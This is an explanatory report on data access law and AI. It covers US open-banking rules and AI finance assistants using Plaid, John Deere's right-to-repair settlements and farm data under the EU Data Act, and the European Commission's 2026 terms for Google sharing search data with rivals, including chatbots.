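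Small apps that buy the result from Plaid get better categories than they could produce themselves, but they also come to depend on Plaid for both the records and the model that interprets them. The 2024 rule would have bound aggregators to the same purpose limit as the apps they serve. It allowed uses reasonably necessary to improve the product the customer had requested, and Plaid could argue that better categories qualify. Selling a model trained on one app's customer data to a different app would be harder to defend. While the court order stands, contracts, privacy policies and older privacy law govern these uses.

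### Assistants that read bank accounts

Large AI companies have become customers of the aggregators. On 15 May 2026 OpenAI began letting US subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT through Plaid, and in June it extended the feature to the cheaper Plus plan. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) lists support for more than 12,000 financial institutions. ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot see full account numbers or move money.

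In OpenAI's example of what connected accounts add, a user asks ChatGPT for help saving a little more over the next few months. Without account data, the model suggests cooking at home and cancelling unused subscriptions. With the data, the same model finds about $1,620 of spending on restaurants and drinks since February, proposes a monthly cap of $450, and builds a plan to save roughly $705 a month.

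A small company could rent a comparable model and buy the same records from Plaid. It would still need to find customers, while OpenAI says more than 200 million people a month already ask ChatGPT about money. OpenAI also plans to work with the financial software company Intuit to let users apply for a recommended credit card inside ChatGPT. Referrals of this kind are a common source of income for free budgeting apps.

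OpenAI acquired some of its expertise from Hiro, a venture-backed personal finance start-up whose team it took over a month before the launch, according to iAfrica. The extra investment that tends to follow open banking doesn't guarantee that newcomers stay independent.

Anthropic announced a similar feature for Claude, which also uses Plaid, in *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026) on 5 November. Claude can read up to two years of transactions, as much history as the 2024 rule would have guaranteed, but cannot transfer or invest money, according to Keverenge's *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (2026). Gemini can analyse spending through Google's own Wallet app. Perplexity uses Plaid for its Computer tool, which divides a task among agents running on different models, according to EMARKETER's *Perplexity expands sources of personal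 financial data for AI analysis*.

Four competing AI companies offer much the same service, and at least three of them rely on the same aggregator. The United States has no equivalent of the Data Act's ban on gatekeepers, so section 1033 does not prevent Google from receiving bank data directly.

Anthropic says it will not train its models on conversations in Claude's personal finance section, while OpenAI applies the user's general ChatGPT training setting, so a user who lets it train on their chats also lets it train on chats about their bank account. If the user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced records within 30 days, but financial details in past conversations remain until the user deletes those conversations.

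Under the 2024 rule, a general setting that allows training on user data would probably not have been enough to permit training on a customer's bank data. Training a general-purpose model on someone's overdraft is not reasonably necessary to answer that person's question about it. A developer might have defended training that improved only the finance feature, because the rule allowed data to be used to improve the requested product. The rule did not count targeted advertising, cross-selling or selling the data as necessary. None of these limits is in force, so a customer's protection against wider use depends largely on the company's own promises, which it can change.

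### Who counts as a representative

The Dodd-Frank Act defines a consumer to include an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. In 2024 the CFPB read "representative" broadly, allowing any company with the customer's authorisation and the required safeguards to request data. Bank industry groups want a narrower reading. One narrower reading would admit only fiduciaries, who are legally required to put the customer's interests first. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* points out that the choice of reading will matter a great deal for AI agents.

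An AI agent is not a legal person, so in practice the question is whether the company that runs it can demand the data. On the broad reading, OpenAI could demand a customer's records from a bank once the customer authorised it to. On a fiduciary reading it probably could not, because it tells users that ChatGPT does not replace professional financial advice, which is hard to reconcile with a fiduciary's duties. Most budgeting apps would also fail the fiduciary test, while a registered investment adviser might pass.

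There is a reasonable case for reading "representative" more narrowly, so that it excludes a lender whose AI agent collects a borrower's bank records. Sierra, which builds customer service agents for businesses, now lets those agents ask a customer to connect a bank account during a conversation. PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants to refinance a loan. If a lender deploys the agent, the agent works for the lender, and the borrower's records may lead to a worse offer as easily as a better one.

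Even under a strict test, bank records could still reach AI systems. Customers could download their own transactions and upload the file to a chatbot. They could also give an agent their password and let it log in as them, which Bank of America has warned its customers against. Banks could also share data voluntarily, because the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main federal law on financial privacy, allows disclosure when a customer directs it.

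The narrow reading would therefore mainly shift bargaining power to the banks. If an AI company is not a representative, it has no right to the data and must accept the bank's terms, including the price. JPMorgan could then admit one assistant, refuse another and favour its own assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably still reach an agreement, directly or through Plaid, because many of the bank's customers use their products. A new company with a better budgeting agent but only 2,000 users would depend on an aggregator's contract to cover it.

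## Farm machinery data: repair rights and field records

No federal rule in force lets American farmers send their machines' data to a company of their choice, which puts them in much the same position as American bank customers. Farmers have gained a right to repair their machines, mainly through settlements with Deere & Company, which makes John Deere equipment, and through a law in Colorado. Repairing a tractor requires some of the data it produces, but the AI that machinery companies sell depends mostly on other data.

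### Fault codes, telemetry and field records

The debate over farm data conflates three kinds of data that have different uses in AI. The first, diagnostic data, consists of fault codes, the software that reads and clears them, and the manuals that explain them. A developer can use the manuals to ground an assistant that answers mechanics' questions. To train a model that diagnoses faults, the developer also needs to know which repair fixed which fault.

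Telemetry is the data a machine records about itself, such as engine hours, fuel use, hydraulic pressure and position. Developers can use it to train models that predict fuel use or breakdowns, as in the compressor example.

Field records describe the land and the crop. They include maps of what a farmer planted, sprayed and harvested, and pictures from cameras on the machine. To make a yield map, a combine harvester measures the grain flowing through it and records its position. A harvester that cuts a strip 9 metres wide at 1.5 metres a second covers 13.5 square metres each second. If 10.8 kilograms of grain pass the sensor in that second, the map shows 8 tonnes per hectare at that spot.

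One hectare produces about 740 such points. Combined with planting and fertiliser maps, they can train a model that recommends how much seed to sow in each part of a field. But all 740 points had the same weather that year, so a model needs records from many seasons and places to predict how a dry spring will affect the crop.

Systems that recognise weeds and obstacles learn from images. Fault codes and telemetry cannot replace those images, because a hydraulic pressure reading does not help distinguish a maize leaf from a thistle leaf.

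### What Deere must supply

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Illinois and Minnesota sued Deere in January 2025. Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin joined the lawsuit the following month, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit* (2026). The plaintiffs alleged that Deere had monopolised repairs by giving its full diagnostic software only to authorised dealers. Deere called the lawsuit baseless and argued that it could not monopolise a service it does not directly provide, according to Raza's *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (2026). Deere settled on 8 July 2026 without admitting or denying the allegations.

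The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), filed in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, requires Deere to offer owners and independent repair businesses in the United States repair resources equivalent to those its dealers have. An appendix lists 27 capabilities, including clearing fault codes, reprogramming electronic controllers, searching technical manuals, viewing live and stored machine readings, and seeing a machine's location on a map. Most are due with the order itself and the rest by 31 December 2026, except for some functions on another manufacturer's engines, which that manufacturer must approve first. The list does not include yield maps, planting or spraying records, or pictures of fields.

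Deere may charge "fair and reasonable" prices, based on factors such as dealers' costs, its own costs and what farmers can afford. Operations Center PRO Service, its main repair tool for customers, launched with an annual licence starting at $195 per machine (John Deere, 2025). A year later the tool had about a thousand daily users, according to a WIRED report quoted in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026).

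The order also covers future tools. Once more than half of Deere's US dealer locations have a new repair tool, Deere must offer it to farmers and independent repairers if it does essentially the same job as an existing resource or is reasonably necessary for repairs. *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026) explains that a tool in use at that many dealers is past the pilot stage and likely to affect competition.

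This provision could widen access to some finished AI tools. The appendix already includes any AI-enhanced search of Deere's manuals. If Deere also built an AI assistant that identified the likely fault from the sound of an engine, and gave it to 60 per cent of its dealer locations, a farmer could argue that it does the same job as Deere's existing diagnostic tools. Deere could answer that the assistant is new, and that it isn't reasonably necessary because a mechanic can restore the machine without it, only more slowly. If Deere gave it to only 45 per cent of locations, the duty would not apply.

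Deere would have to report the 60 per cent release to the FTC and the five states within ten days if it had no plans to offer farmers an equivalent. It must also file reports every 60 days until it has supplied everything on the schedule, and once a year throughout the order's term. The reports must list complaints and the buyer, price and terms of every licence. The order lasts ten years, and the court may extend it if Deere violates it. For four years after it expires, the FTC and the states can still go to court over earlier violations and ask for the order to apply for at least four more years.

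The order takes full legal effect only when the judge signs it, and the FTC still listed the case as pending in late July. Deere agreed to comply in the meantime.

The order goes further than the EU Data Act in one respect. By the end of 2026, Deere must give owners its Machine Health Insights, which are alerts about a machine's condition, in near real time, while manufacturers in the EU can keep the warnings they infer from a machine's readings. But the order leaves out much of what a rival would need to build such alerts. Farmers will be able to search the solutions published by Deere's technical assistance centre for dealers, but not the cases dealers submit to it. Those cases include the symptoms and what the mechanic tried, so they would make better training examples than finished instructions.

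### The class settlement and state laws

Farmers had already sued Deere themselves. In April 2026 the company agreed to pay $99 million to those who had paid its dealers for repairs to large equipment since January 2018, and to supply repair tools for ten years. Members of the class would recover between 26 and 53 per cent of what they were overcharged, compared with a typical recovery of 5 to 15 per cent, according to a report in The Drive that Tsai quotes. The class should have more than 200,000 members, so if everyone claimed, the average payment would be less than $500 before legal fees.

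Some farmers think John Deere's $99 million class-action settlement gives them too little. Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) reports an objection from Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer and former lead plaintiff. The judge has given the settlement preliminary approval and will hold a fairness hearing on 19 January 2027. In 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*, Nathan Proctor of the consumer group U.S. PIRG called the FTC settlement much better than the farmers' deal. Deere and the farmers have since agreed that both settlements cover the same repair resources, so the class action adds money but no further data.

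Colorado was the first state to pass a repair law for farm equipment. Since January 2024, manufacturers there have had to provide parts, embedded software, firmware, tools and manuals to owners and independent repairers, according to Plural Policy's *Consumer Right To Repair Agricultural Equipment* (2023). Signing a national memorandum of understanding does not exempt a manufacturer from these duties, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the act (2023). The law would lapse if Congress passed its own.

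Iowa came closer to regulating field records. In April 2026 its House of Representatives passed a bill that would give farmers repair rights as well as ownership and control of the data their equipment collects, according to Iowa Public Radio's *‘Right to repair’ farm equipment bill passes Iowa House* (2026). The bill would also stop manufacturers selling data, such as yield readings from a combine, to businesses that might use it to set individual prices. J.D. Scholten, a Democratic representative, warned in KIWA Radio's *‘Right to Repair’ Bill Clears Iowa House on 70-to-18 Vote* that a company with harvest data could work out which farmers could afford to pay more for seed or fertiliser.

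Deere's spokesperson told Brownfield Ag News that the Iowa bill was unnecessary because farmers already have the tools they need. The bill still had to pass the state Senate, and Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026), published in late August, did not list Iowa among the states with repair laws of any kind. Even if the bill became law, owning the data would not give farmers a practical way to move it. The law would also have to require manufacturers to send the data to a recipient in a usable format, and press accounts of the bill don't mention such a requirement.

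None of these measures gives a rival the records that Deere has gathered from many farms. With a customer's consent, an independent mechanic can look at the readings from that customer's tractor to fix it.

### From voluntary codes to a European right

Farm groups and manufacturers first tried to settle who controls field records by agreement. In 2014 the American Farm Bureau Federation and a group of agricultural companies, including Deere, adopted principles under which farmers own the information their operations generate. A European code followed in 2018. Those who signed it included Copa-Cogeca, which represents farmers and their cooperatives, and CEMA, the machinery manufacturers' association. The code gives the "data originator", usually the farmer, the leading role in deciding who may use the data.

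Both codes leave the details to contracts, and a farmer who wants a particular brand of combine has little power to change the manufacturer's contract. Voluntary promises on repairs also worked poorly in the United States. Under memorandums between Deere and farm groups, tools and parts were often unavailable, worse than what dealers had or unreasonably expensive, according to 404 Media, and farmers had little or no way to enforce the memorandums.

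The Data Act's main change for tractor owners in the EU is that access to their data no longer depends on the manufacturer's goodwill. Deere already lets farmers share the field records they keep on its online platform, Operations Center, with outside software companies that accept its terms. American farmers rely on Deere to keep offering this, whereas a Danish farmer can demand the data and have Deere send it, at a regulated price, to an app company that isn't one of its partners.

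The Danish farmer's right probably covers most of a yield map, because grain flow, moisture and position are sensor readings that need only modest processing. It doesn't cover a seeding recommendation that the manufacturer's model derived from the map. Coverage is less clear for information the farmer typed in, such as the wheat variety, but the farmer can supply that again.

Farm groups such as Copa-Cogeca argue that farmers should control their field records and share in the value those records create. Manufacturers worry that competitors could learn how a machine works from detailed readings, and that they will have to pay for interfaces that other companies profit from. The first concern is more convincing for engine control data than for yield maps, because a map of one farm's wheat harvest reveals very little about the combine.

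### How manufacturers build AI from their machines

Deere's See & Spray system is a product built on field images. A 120-foot sprayer boom, the long arm that carries the nozzles, has 36 downward-facing cameras. Software on the machine identifies weeds in the images, and the sprayer opens only the nozzles above them.

Deere's sprayer software was trained to tell crops from weeds on pictures in which people had marked both. Deere can improve it by collecting pictures of situations in which it fails, having people label them and retraining the model. It can then send the new version to sprayers already in use. Search engines have the same feedback loop between users, data and quality, but their data comes from searches instead of fields.

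Deere reported that farmers used See & Spray on more than 1 million acres in 2024 and cut their herbicide use by 59 per cent on average. In 2025 it reported more than 5 million acres and savings of nearly 50 per cent. These savings don't measure the detector's accuracy, because they also depend on how weedy the fields are. At one picture per square metre, the system's cameras would take about 20 billion pictures over 5 million acres. Deere doesn't publish how many it keeps. Most would be near-duplicates, so the advantage lies in being able to pick out the few thousand that show something new.

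The same approach works for autonomous tractors, which must distinguish open ground from a person, a ditch or a fallen branch. When Deere presented an autonomous tractor in January 2022, it said it had trained the vision system on about 50 million images. The unusual images matter even more here, because a tractor can work for weeks without encountering a child or a dog.

Deere's competitors have often bought weed-detection technology. CNH, which makes Case IH and New Holland machines, acquired the camera-spraying company Augmenta in 2023. AGCO, the owner of Fendt, took over most of Trimble's farm technology business in 2024, and Trimble had earlier bought Bilberry, a French weed-detection start-up. Deere itself got See & Spray by buying Blue River Technology, a Californian start-up, for $305 million in 2017. Augmenta, Bilberry and Blue River all developed working weed detectors without any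 right to a manufacturer's data.

### A start-up trains a weed detector

Suppose a start-up in Denmark wants to train a weed detector for maize and sell it as a camera kit that farmers can fit to their existing sprayers. It needs labelled pictures of maize and weeds at the right stage of growth, in the soils and light found in its customers' fields.

| Source | What the start-up can get | Use in training the detector |
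|---|---|---|
| Deere's US settlements and Colorado's law | Fault codes, manuals, repair software, machine readings | None |
| EU Data Act | Readings from the sprayers of farmers who agree, and possibly stored camera pictures | Limited |
| Farmers' own records | Yield and spraying maps | Checking whether the kit saves herbicide without losing yield |
| Public image sets | Thousands of labelled plant pictures, mostly of other crops and regions | A starting point |
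| General vision models | Software that can outline objects in a picture | Cheaper labelling |
| Its own cameras | Pictures from its customers' fields | Most of the training set |
| Manufacturer only | Labelled fleet pictures, the trained model, its record of past mistakes | Unavailable |

The start-up can request data under the Data Act only through farmers who own camera sprayers, and it may find few pictures to request. If a sprayer analyses each picture on board and then deletes it, the manufacturer has no pictures to share. If the sprayer uploads some pictures, the start-up still has to show that they count as sensor data. The Act's preamble excludes content that a user records, such as films and photographs. A picture that a sprayer takes automatically to find weeds looks more like a sensor reading, but no court has settled the question.

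The manufacturer's labels are harder to get, because they result from its own model or investment. The start-up could instead use the log of when each nozzle opened. Since the sprayer opens a nozzle only where it detects a weed, the log amounts to a map of weeds, which the start-up could match with its own pictures of the same field. The manufacturer could object that the log contains its algorithm's inferences, and the start-up could answer that the log only records what the machine did.

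Even if the start-up won that argument, the ban on developing a competing connected product could stop it using the data. Its camera kit would do the same job as the manufacturer's, so training on the manufacturer's data would be risky. If the start-up instead photographed fields from a drone and sold farmers weed maps, it would be offering a service, and the Act allows competing services.

Public image sets avoid these legal problems. DeepWeeds, which Olsen and colleagues released in 2019, has 17,509 labelled pictures of eight weed species from the rangelands of northern Australia. CottonWeedDet12 has 5,648 pictures of weeds in American cotton fields. A model trained on them would learn something about leaf shapes, but images from Danish maize fields would show unfamiliar weeds against different soil. As the earlier test on financial documents showed, a mismatch like this can make a model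 lose most of its score.

General vision models help more, because they have already learned to separate objects from their background. Meta's Segment Anything, which the company released for free use in 2023 after training it on 11 million pictures, can outline a leaf without knowing what plant it belongs to. The start-up's staff then only have to correct the outline and name the plant. Suppose they collect 40,000 pictures with ten plants in each. If outlining a plant by hand takes 30 seconds, labelling takes about 3,300 hours, or €83,000 at €25 an hour. If checking and naming an outline takes 6 seconds, the work takes about 670 hours and costs under €17,000. (These times and prices are invented.)

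A general model can't replace rare examples. If one picture in 10,000 shows maize whose leaves have curled from lack of water and look like grass weeds, the start-up's 40,000 pictures contain about four. A fleet that photographs 20 billion square metres collects about 2 million. The start-up can narrow the gap by, for example, visiting dry fields in June, but it has to know in advance which conditions will cause trouble, while the manufacturer learns this from its sprayers' mistakes.

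The start-up's best source of new pictures is therefore the kits it sells, which can photograph customers' fields if the customers agree, without the manufacturer's permission. Carbon Robotics, a Seattle company that makes laser weeding machines, took this route. In February 2026 it announced a plant recognition model trained on about 150 million labelled plants from its own machines. A small firm can therefore build a large collection of field pictures without a data access law, but it first has to get its machines into enough fields.

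## Google search data under the EU Digital Markets Act

A search engine learns mostly from the people who use it, but few people use an engine with poor results, so a new engine has little data to learn from. Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that regulates large platforms designated as "gatekeepers", was meant to solve this problem. It requires a gatekeeper with a search engine to share ranking, query, click and view data with rival engines that ask for it, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms and after anonymising personal data. Google is the only company this applies to. The duty took effect in March 2024, but rivals took almost no data on the terms Google offered, and in July 2026 the European Commission set new ones.

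### What Google records about a search

Suppose a farmer in Denmark types "fendt 724 hydraulic leak" into Google. The query data consists of those words, any correction or suggestion that changed them, and the language, device and region. The view data lists what the results page showed, such as links, videos, ads and an AI-written summary. The ranking data gives the position of each item. The click data records what the farmer did, such as opening the third link, coming back after eight seconds, then opening the fifth and not returning.

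The fifth page probably answered the question and the third did not. If many searchers behave the same way, the search engine has good evidence about the two pages, but it has to allow for position because people tend to click the top links. In an invented example, the first link usually gets 28 per cent of clicks and the fifth gets 5 per cent. A fifth link with 12 per cent is then doing unusually well, and a first link with 25 per cent is doing slightly worse than usual. A ranking model trained on such cases would move the fifth link up. A rival that saw the clicks without the positions would conclude that the first link was about twice as good as the fifth.

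The data also helps with other parts of a search engine, according to PPC Land, a trade news site that analysed the Commission's reasoning. An engine can only return pages in its index, its searchable copy of the web. Many large websites allow Google's crawler but block those of smaller search engines, so a rival can use a list of the addresses Google's users see to find pages missing from its index. If people often follow one query with a similar one without clicking anything, the second would be a good suggestion for people who type the first.

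The Commission requires Google to report that an ad appeared and how people interacted with it, but not the ad's address. In the Commission's example, some people who search for "odm" want hockey results and others want original design manufacturers. Seventy per cent click a hockey ad, 10 per cent click an ordinary hockey link and 20 per cent click an ordinary link about manufacturers. A rival with no data on the ad would wrongly infer that most people meant manufacturers. With the required data, the rival will know that most searchers clicked an ad, but not that the ad was about hockey.

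A chatbot that bases its answers on web pages depends on the same search technology. If its search component misses the right repair manual, the language model can't use it.

### How much the data improves search

A search engine learns fastest about the queries people repeat most. Suppose people searching for the same thing click one page 30 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent when each appears in the same position. The engine needs about 300 searches, 150 for each page, to be reasonably sure which is better. If Google receives that query 10,000 times a day, it has enough data in under an hour, and a rival with a ninetieth of Google's traffic has enough in three days. If Google receives it ten times a day, Google needs a month and the rival needs more than seven years.

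Over 13 months, between 80 and 90 per cent of the distinct queries Google received worldwide were each entered by only one user. A search engine cannot learn about these queries from repetition, so it trains a model on many similar ones instead. The record of a rare search is therefore useful as a training example even if nobody types the same words again.

In 2006, Microsoft researchers Agichtein, Brill and Dumais measured the value of such records. They added user behaviour from more than 3,000 queries and 12 million interactions with a popular search engine to ranking methods that already worked well, and accuracy rose by up to 31 per cent relative to the original methods. Klein and colleagues later studied Cliqz, a small German search engine that has since closed. Its results were about as good as Google's when it had enough data, and the overall gap in quality came from less popular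 queries. To check that data was the cause, the researchers varied the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed, and found the same pattern.

Search queries are more valuable when they come with users' search histories. Schaefer and Sapi found in data from Yahoo that results for a search term improved as more people searched for it, and improved faster when Yahoo had longer histories of those people's searches. A search engine that receives Google's queries without these histories will therefore probably learn less from each record than Google does.

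Allcott and colleagues, who studied Microsoft's Bing in 2025, are more sceptical about sharing. Using Bing's logs, they estimated that Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches that end in a click from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent, too little to draw many users to Bing. But Bing already had many searches to learn from. The Cliqz and Bing studies are compatible if extra data helps less as an engine accumulates more, and together they suggest that a small engine would gain more from Google's data than Microsoft would.

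Language models may also be reducing the need for click data. In 2023 Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft found that a language model could judge a page's relevance to a query more accurately than hired human raters, at a fraction of the cost, and that training on its judgements produced better ranking models. A chatbot developer can use its own model this way. The Commission nevertheless holds that Google's search data makes its chatbots better than ChatGPT, Mistral's Vibe and Claude at finding web content. Companies that might receive the data rated the time users spend on results 4.2 out of 5 for importance in improving search, but they have an interest in getting it. No public study appears to have measured how much Google's data would improve a modern chatbot's answers.

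### An offer with one taker

Google opened a programme to license its search data the day before its duty to share that data took effect. For each query, the dataset gave the results, their average rank over three months and the number of times people saw and clicked them, by country and, where possible, by type of device. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. It also withheld the figures for results that too few people had viewed.

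These two tests removed between 90 and 100 per cent of unique queries but only 30 to 40 per cent of query volume. The percentages differ because a popular query such as "weather" counts once as a unique query but adds to query volume every time someone types it. Google was keeping the common searches, from which rivals already learn quickly, and discarding the rare ones. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* (2026) reported that, at a workshop in July 2025, the search engine DuckDuckGo put the loss at more than 99 per cent of distinct queries, and the Czech engine Seznam estimated that only 2 per cent of the unique data would be productive. Google replied that its method was state of the art and invited rivals to propose a better one.

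The prices also deterred buyers. Google charged between €1.50 and €9 per thousand unique queries, depending on the buyer's search revenue, so the full file for one quarter cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million. Four files a year would have cost even the smallest buyers about €6.4 million. Only one company took a licence, and it bought just a small sample.

The European Commission opened specification proceedings in January 2026. In these proceedings, it specifies in detail how a gatekeeper must meet an existing duty (European Commission, *Consultation on the proposed measures for Google Search data sharing*, 2026). The resulting decision is binding, but it doesn't find that Google broke the law and carries no fine.

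| | Google's offer | The July 2026 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Test for including a query | 30 users typed identical text | More than 50 users used each name, number or word in it, and it is not unusually long |
| Unique queries lost to the user threshold | 90–100% | 10–20% |
| Form of the data | Quarterly totals | Records of individual searches |
| Age on arrival | 4.5 months on average | At least 7 days |
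| Location | Country | Region of about 150,000 to 800,000 people where enough people searched |
| Price | By the buyer's revenue | Google's added costs plus a capped return |
| Longest access | 3 years | 5 years |

### When a chatbot is a search engine

Alphabet, Google's parent, argued that chatbot providers should get none of the data. Only providers of online search engines have a right to it, and Alphabet classed chatbots as virtual assistants. It said that people use chatbots for different purposes than search engines and that chatbots can't handle navigational queries, in which someone types a site's name to reach it.

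The Commission relied on the legal definition of a search engine, which covers a service that lets people search in principle all websites, on any subject, and returns results in any format. It found that chatbots answer navigational queries, since they can supply links. Their search components crawl, index, retrieve and rank much as an ordinary search engine does. One company, which the Commission did not name, is building an engine to answer about 80 per cent of its traffic from its own index.

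Wolters Kluwer's analysis of the April draft questioned this reading because many chatbots don't invite users to search all websites. It also warned that the data might help chatbots pull further ahead of traditional search rivals. The first objection is weaker for chatbots that search the live web when needed, which are the only ones the Commission's definition covers. The second is a reason to watch who benefits, but it has little bearing on what the law's definition means.

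An applicant must have at least 50,000 average monthly users of its search service in the EU. It must also have offered search there for the last two consecutive years or, if it was founded less than two years ago, have raised more than €50 million. Read literally, these conditions exclude a company founded three years ago that added search last year, however much money it has raised. Alphabet wanted a higher user threshold, but the Commission replied that Article 6(11) gives "any" provider of a search engine the right to the data.

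Alphabet may reject applicants that are under EU sanctions, controlled by a country that poses serious cyber security or data protection risks, or unable to protect the data adequately outside Europe. Unlike the Data Act, Article 6(11) doesn't exclude gatekeepers, so Microsoft could apply for Bing.

### From searches to anonymous records

Alphabet will have to process each day's searches before sharing them. For the farmer's search, it would first delete the account name, internet address and device identifier, and reduce the exact time to the day. It would then check the query against a list of words, names and numbers that more than 50 signed-in users in Europe had included in their searches over 13 months. "Hydraulic" and "leak" would pass. If the farmer had added a mechanic's full name that only 12 people had ever searched for, Alphabet would delete the whole record.

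Alphabet must also delete long queries from the data it shares. The limit for each language is the length below which 95 per cent of unique queries fall. This rule may hurt chatbot providers most, because people tend to ask chatbots longer questions than they type into a search box. The order covers AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, but Alphabet has to share only the first query of each session. The Commission also counts searches through Gemini as Google searches, but has left the terms for sharing them to later talks.

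Alphabet next checks the combination of region, language and device type. It may keep the Viborg region in the record only if at least 1,000 signed-in users searched with the same combination that day. Otherwise it replaces the region with "Denmark", and if there are still fewer than 1,000 users, it deletes the record. A Danish-language search from a tablet in rural Finland would probably be deleted.

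Finally, Alphabet may link at most three related queries from the same person, for example when the farmer rewords a failed search. These short sequences show a rival how people rephrase questions, but they lack the kind of personal histories that sped up learning at Yahoo.

The Commission had proposed weaker protection in April. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* points out that the draft required groups of only 50 users and included exact times. Exact times make it easier to identify people by matching the data with other dated records about them. Researchers identified people in a supposedly anonymous set of Netflix ratings by comparing it with dated reviews on a public film site.

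### Whether recipients could identify searchers

Alphabet's main objection is that the data would still expose people. It says its own team identified several people in the draft data in under two hours, and told journalists that some matches revealed sensitive details such as pregnancy. Alphabet also argues that the data must be fully anonymous before it leaves Google, so a contract with the recipient cannot make up for flaws in the anonymization.

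The Commission replies that the duty is to anonymise the person who searched, not everyone whose name appears in a query. A search for the footballer Kylian Mbappé can therefore stay in the data, although privacy law still protects Mbappé. In the Commission's view, processing the data should make the risk of identification low, and contracts and audits should then make it insignificant.

The Commission also criticised Alphabet's test. A team of 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts had worked on it for at least two months, with considerable computing power and prior knowledge of the data, and without the security controls that recipients must have. The examples were selected worst cases, and none showed that an attacker could find the records of a person chosen in advance or identify people in large numbers. In one week of European data, Alphabet found about 2,400 queries containing both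 a name and an exact address before applying the rule on rare terms, which the Commission considers very few.

Its own outside experts tried to group separate searches by the same person. Grouped searches can reveal who made them, as in 2006, when journalists identified users of the internet company AOL from lists of their queries. For searches on similar topics in a group of 1,000, the experts' guesses were right as little as 10 per cent of the time, and for unrelated searches they did hardly better than chance. They had more success with very similar searches. Their report gave a success rate of 20 per cent for these in groups of 5,000, but Alphabet spotted the error, and the correct figure was about 50 per cent. However, linking very similar searches, such as several about one tractor, reveals much less than linking a person's illness to their home town.

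The Commission's evidence that mass identification is unlikely is stronger than the evidence against it, but a few people could still be identified from their searches. If a recipient could trace one record in ten million, a dataset of a billion searches a day would expose a hundred people daily. Wolters Kluwer also notes that a query made entirely of common words can still be unique, and the final rules would not filter it out.

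The public consultation drew more than 140 comments, many of them critical. These don't settle the matter, because Alphabet had contacted over 60 organisations and individuals about the consultation and confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. The Commission says it judged every comment on its merits.

### Delay, duration and price

The European Commission first proposed that Google share data daily. Alphabet objected that near-real-time sharing had no legal basis, would harm Google and its users, and was technically impracticable. Recipients will now get daily batches of data that is at least seven days old. They can't use it to rank same-day news about an earthquake, but the delay hardly matters for searches about hydraulic leaks. Each recipient may receive data for up to five years, and the Commission expects this limit to encourage recipients to develop their own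 search technology.

Alphabet wanted a price based on the data's value, which some of its estimates put at more than $20 billion. The Commission rejected this approach because there is no comparable price from a competitive market, and it limited Google's price to the costs that sharing adds. Google may charge for preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a return on the capital this requires, but not for building Google Search or collecting the data.

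Recipients share the common costs equally, whatever their size. Suppose that preparing the data costs Google €20 million once and €6 million a year after that. These figures are invented and leave out the return on capital and each recipient's own connection costs. If ten companies take part, each pays €2 million at the start and €600,000 a year, or €5 million over five years. The smallest buyers would have paid more than that for a single year of data under Google's old prices. If only four companies take part, each pays €12.5 million over five years, so a small search engine has a financial reason to want many rivals to apply.

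Google may add a margin if the recipient runs a search engine and meets the size thresholds for a gatekeeper, such as a market value of €75 billion. Microsoft and probably OpenAI would qualify. The margin can't exceed Google Search's own percentage margin. If that were 40 per cent, a €5 million bill would rise to about €8.3 million at most, which is a small amount for either company. Small and medium-sized recipients never pay the margin.

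A cost-based price protects recipients from being overcharged, but it gives Google no commercial reason to cooperate. Wolters Kluwer compares this arrangement with patent licensing, where the owner wants as many paying customers as possible. Google would earn almost nothing from sharing and would strengthen its competitors, so it has an incentive to delay or supply worse data. To limit this, the Commission requires Google to report every quarter how many queries each privacy rule removed and to justify any delay beyond the minimum. But the order does not give recipients temporary access while they dispute the price with Google.

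Alphabet also makes an argument about incentives, saying that rivals could use detailed ranking data to imitate its algorithms and free-ride on its investment, which would amount to expropriation. The Commission answers that Google keeps its algorithms and its full data, and that lawmakers themselves listed ranking data in Article 6(11). Recipients may not systematically replicate Google's results, but this rule will be hard to apply because a model trained to predict what users click will often learn to predict what Google ranks first.

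### Better search without a better model

Recipients may use the data to improve crawling, ranking, spelling suggestions and the grounding of chatbots. They may not use it for advertising profiles or to train a general-purpose AI model. The distinction is clear in a chatbot made of separate parts. If one model turns questions into search phrases, another ranks the pages and a general-purpose model writes the answers, the developer may train the first two on Google's data but not the third.

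In many newer chatbots, the general-purpose model decides what to search for and which pages to open. A developer could train it by rewarding it for opening pages where Google's users had stayed a long time. This would improve grounding, which is a permitted purpose, but the Commission's ban on training the model that underlies a chatbot seems to rule it out. Yet the Commission's rules also require safety tests of any "chatbot models" that a recipient trains or fine-tunes on the data, so it must expect some training of this kind. A developer could reasonably argue that the rules allow a separate copy of its model, fine-tuned for search and used for nothing else. Putting that copy's improvements back into the main model would be difficult to defend.

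Indirect uses are even harder to police. A developer is allowed to improve its ranking model with Google's data. If its chatbot then gives better answers and the developer trains its next general-purpose model on those conversations, some of what the ranking model learned from Google's users reaches the new model, although none of Google's records do. This is probably lawful, because a ban would stop developers from learning from their own products.

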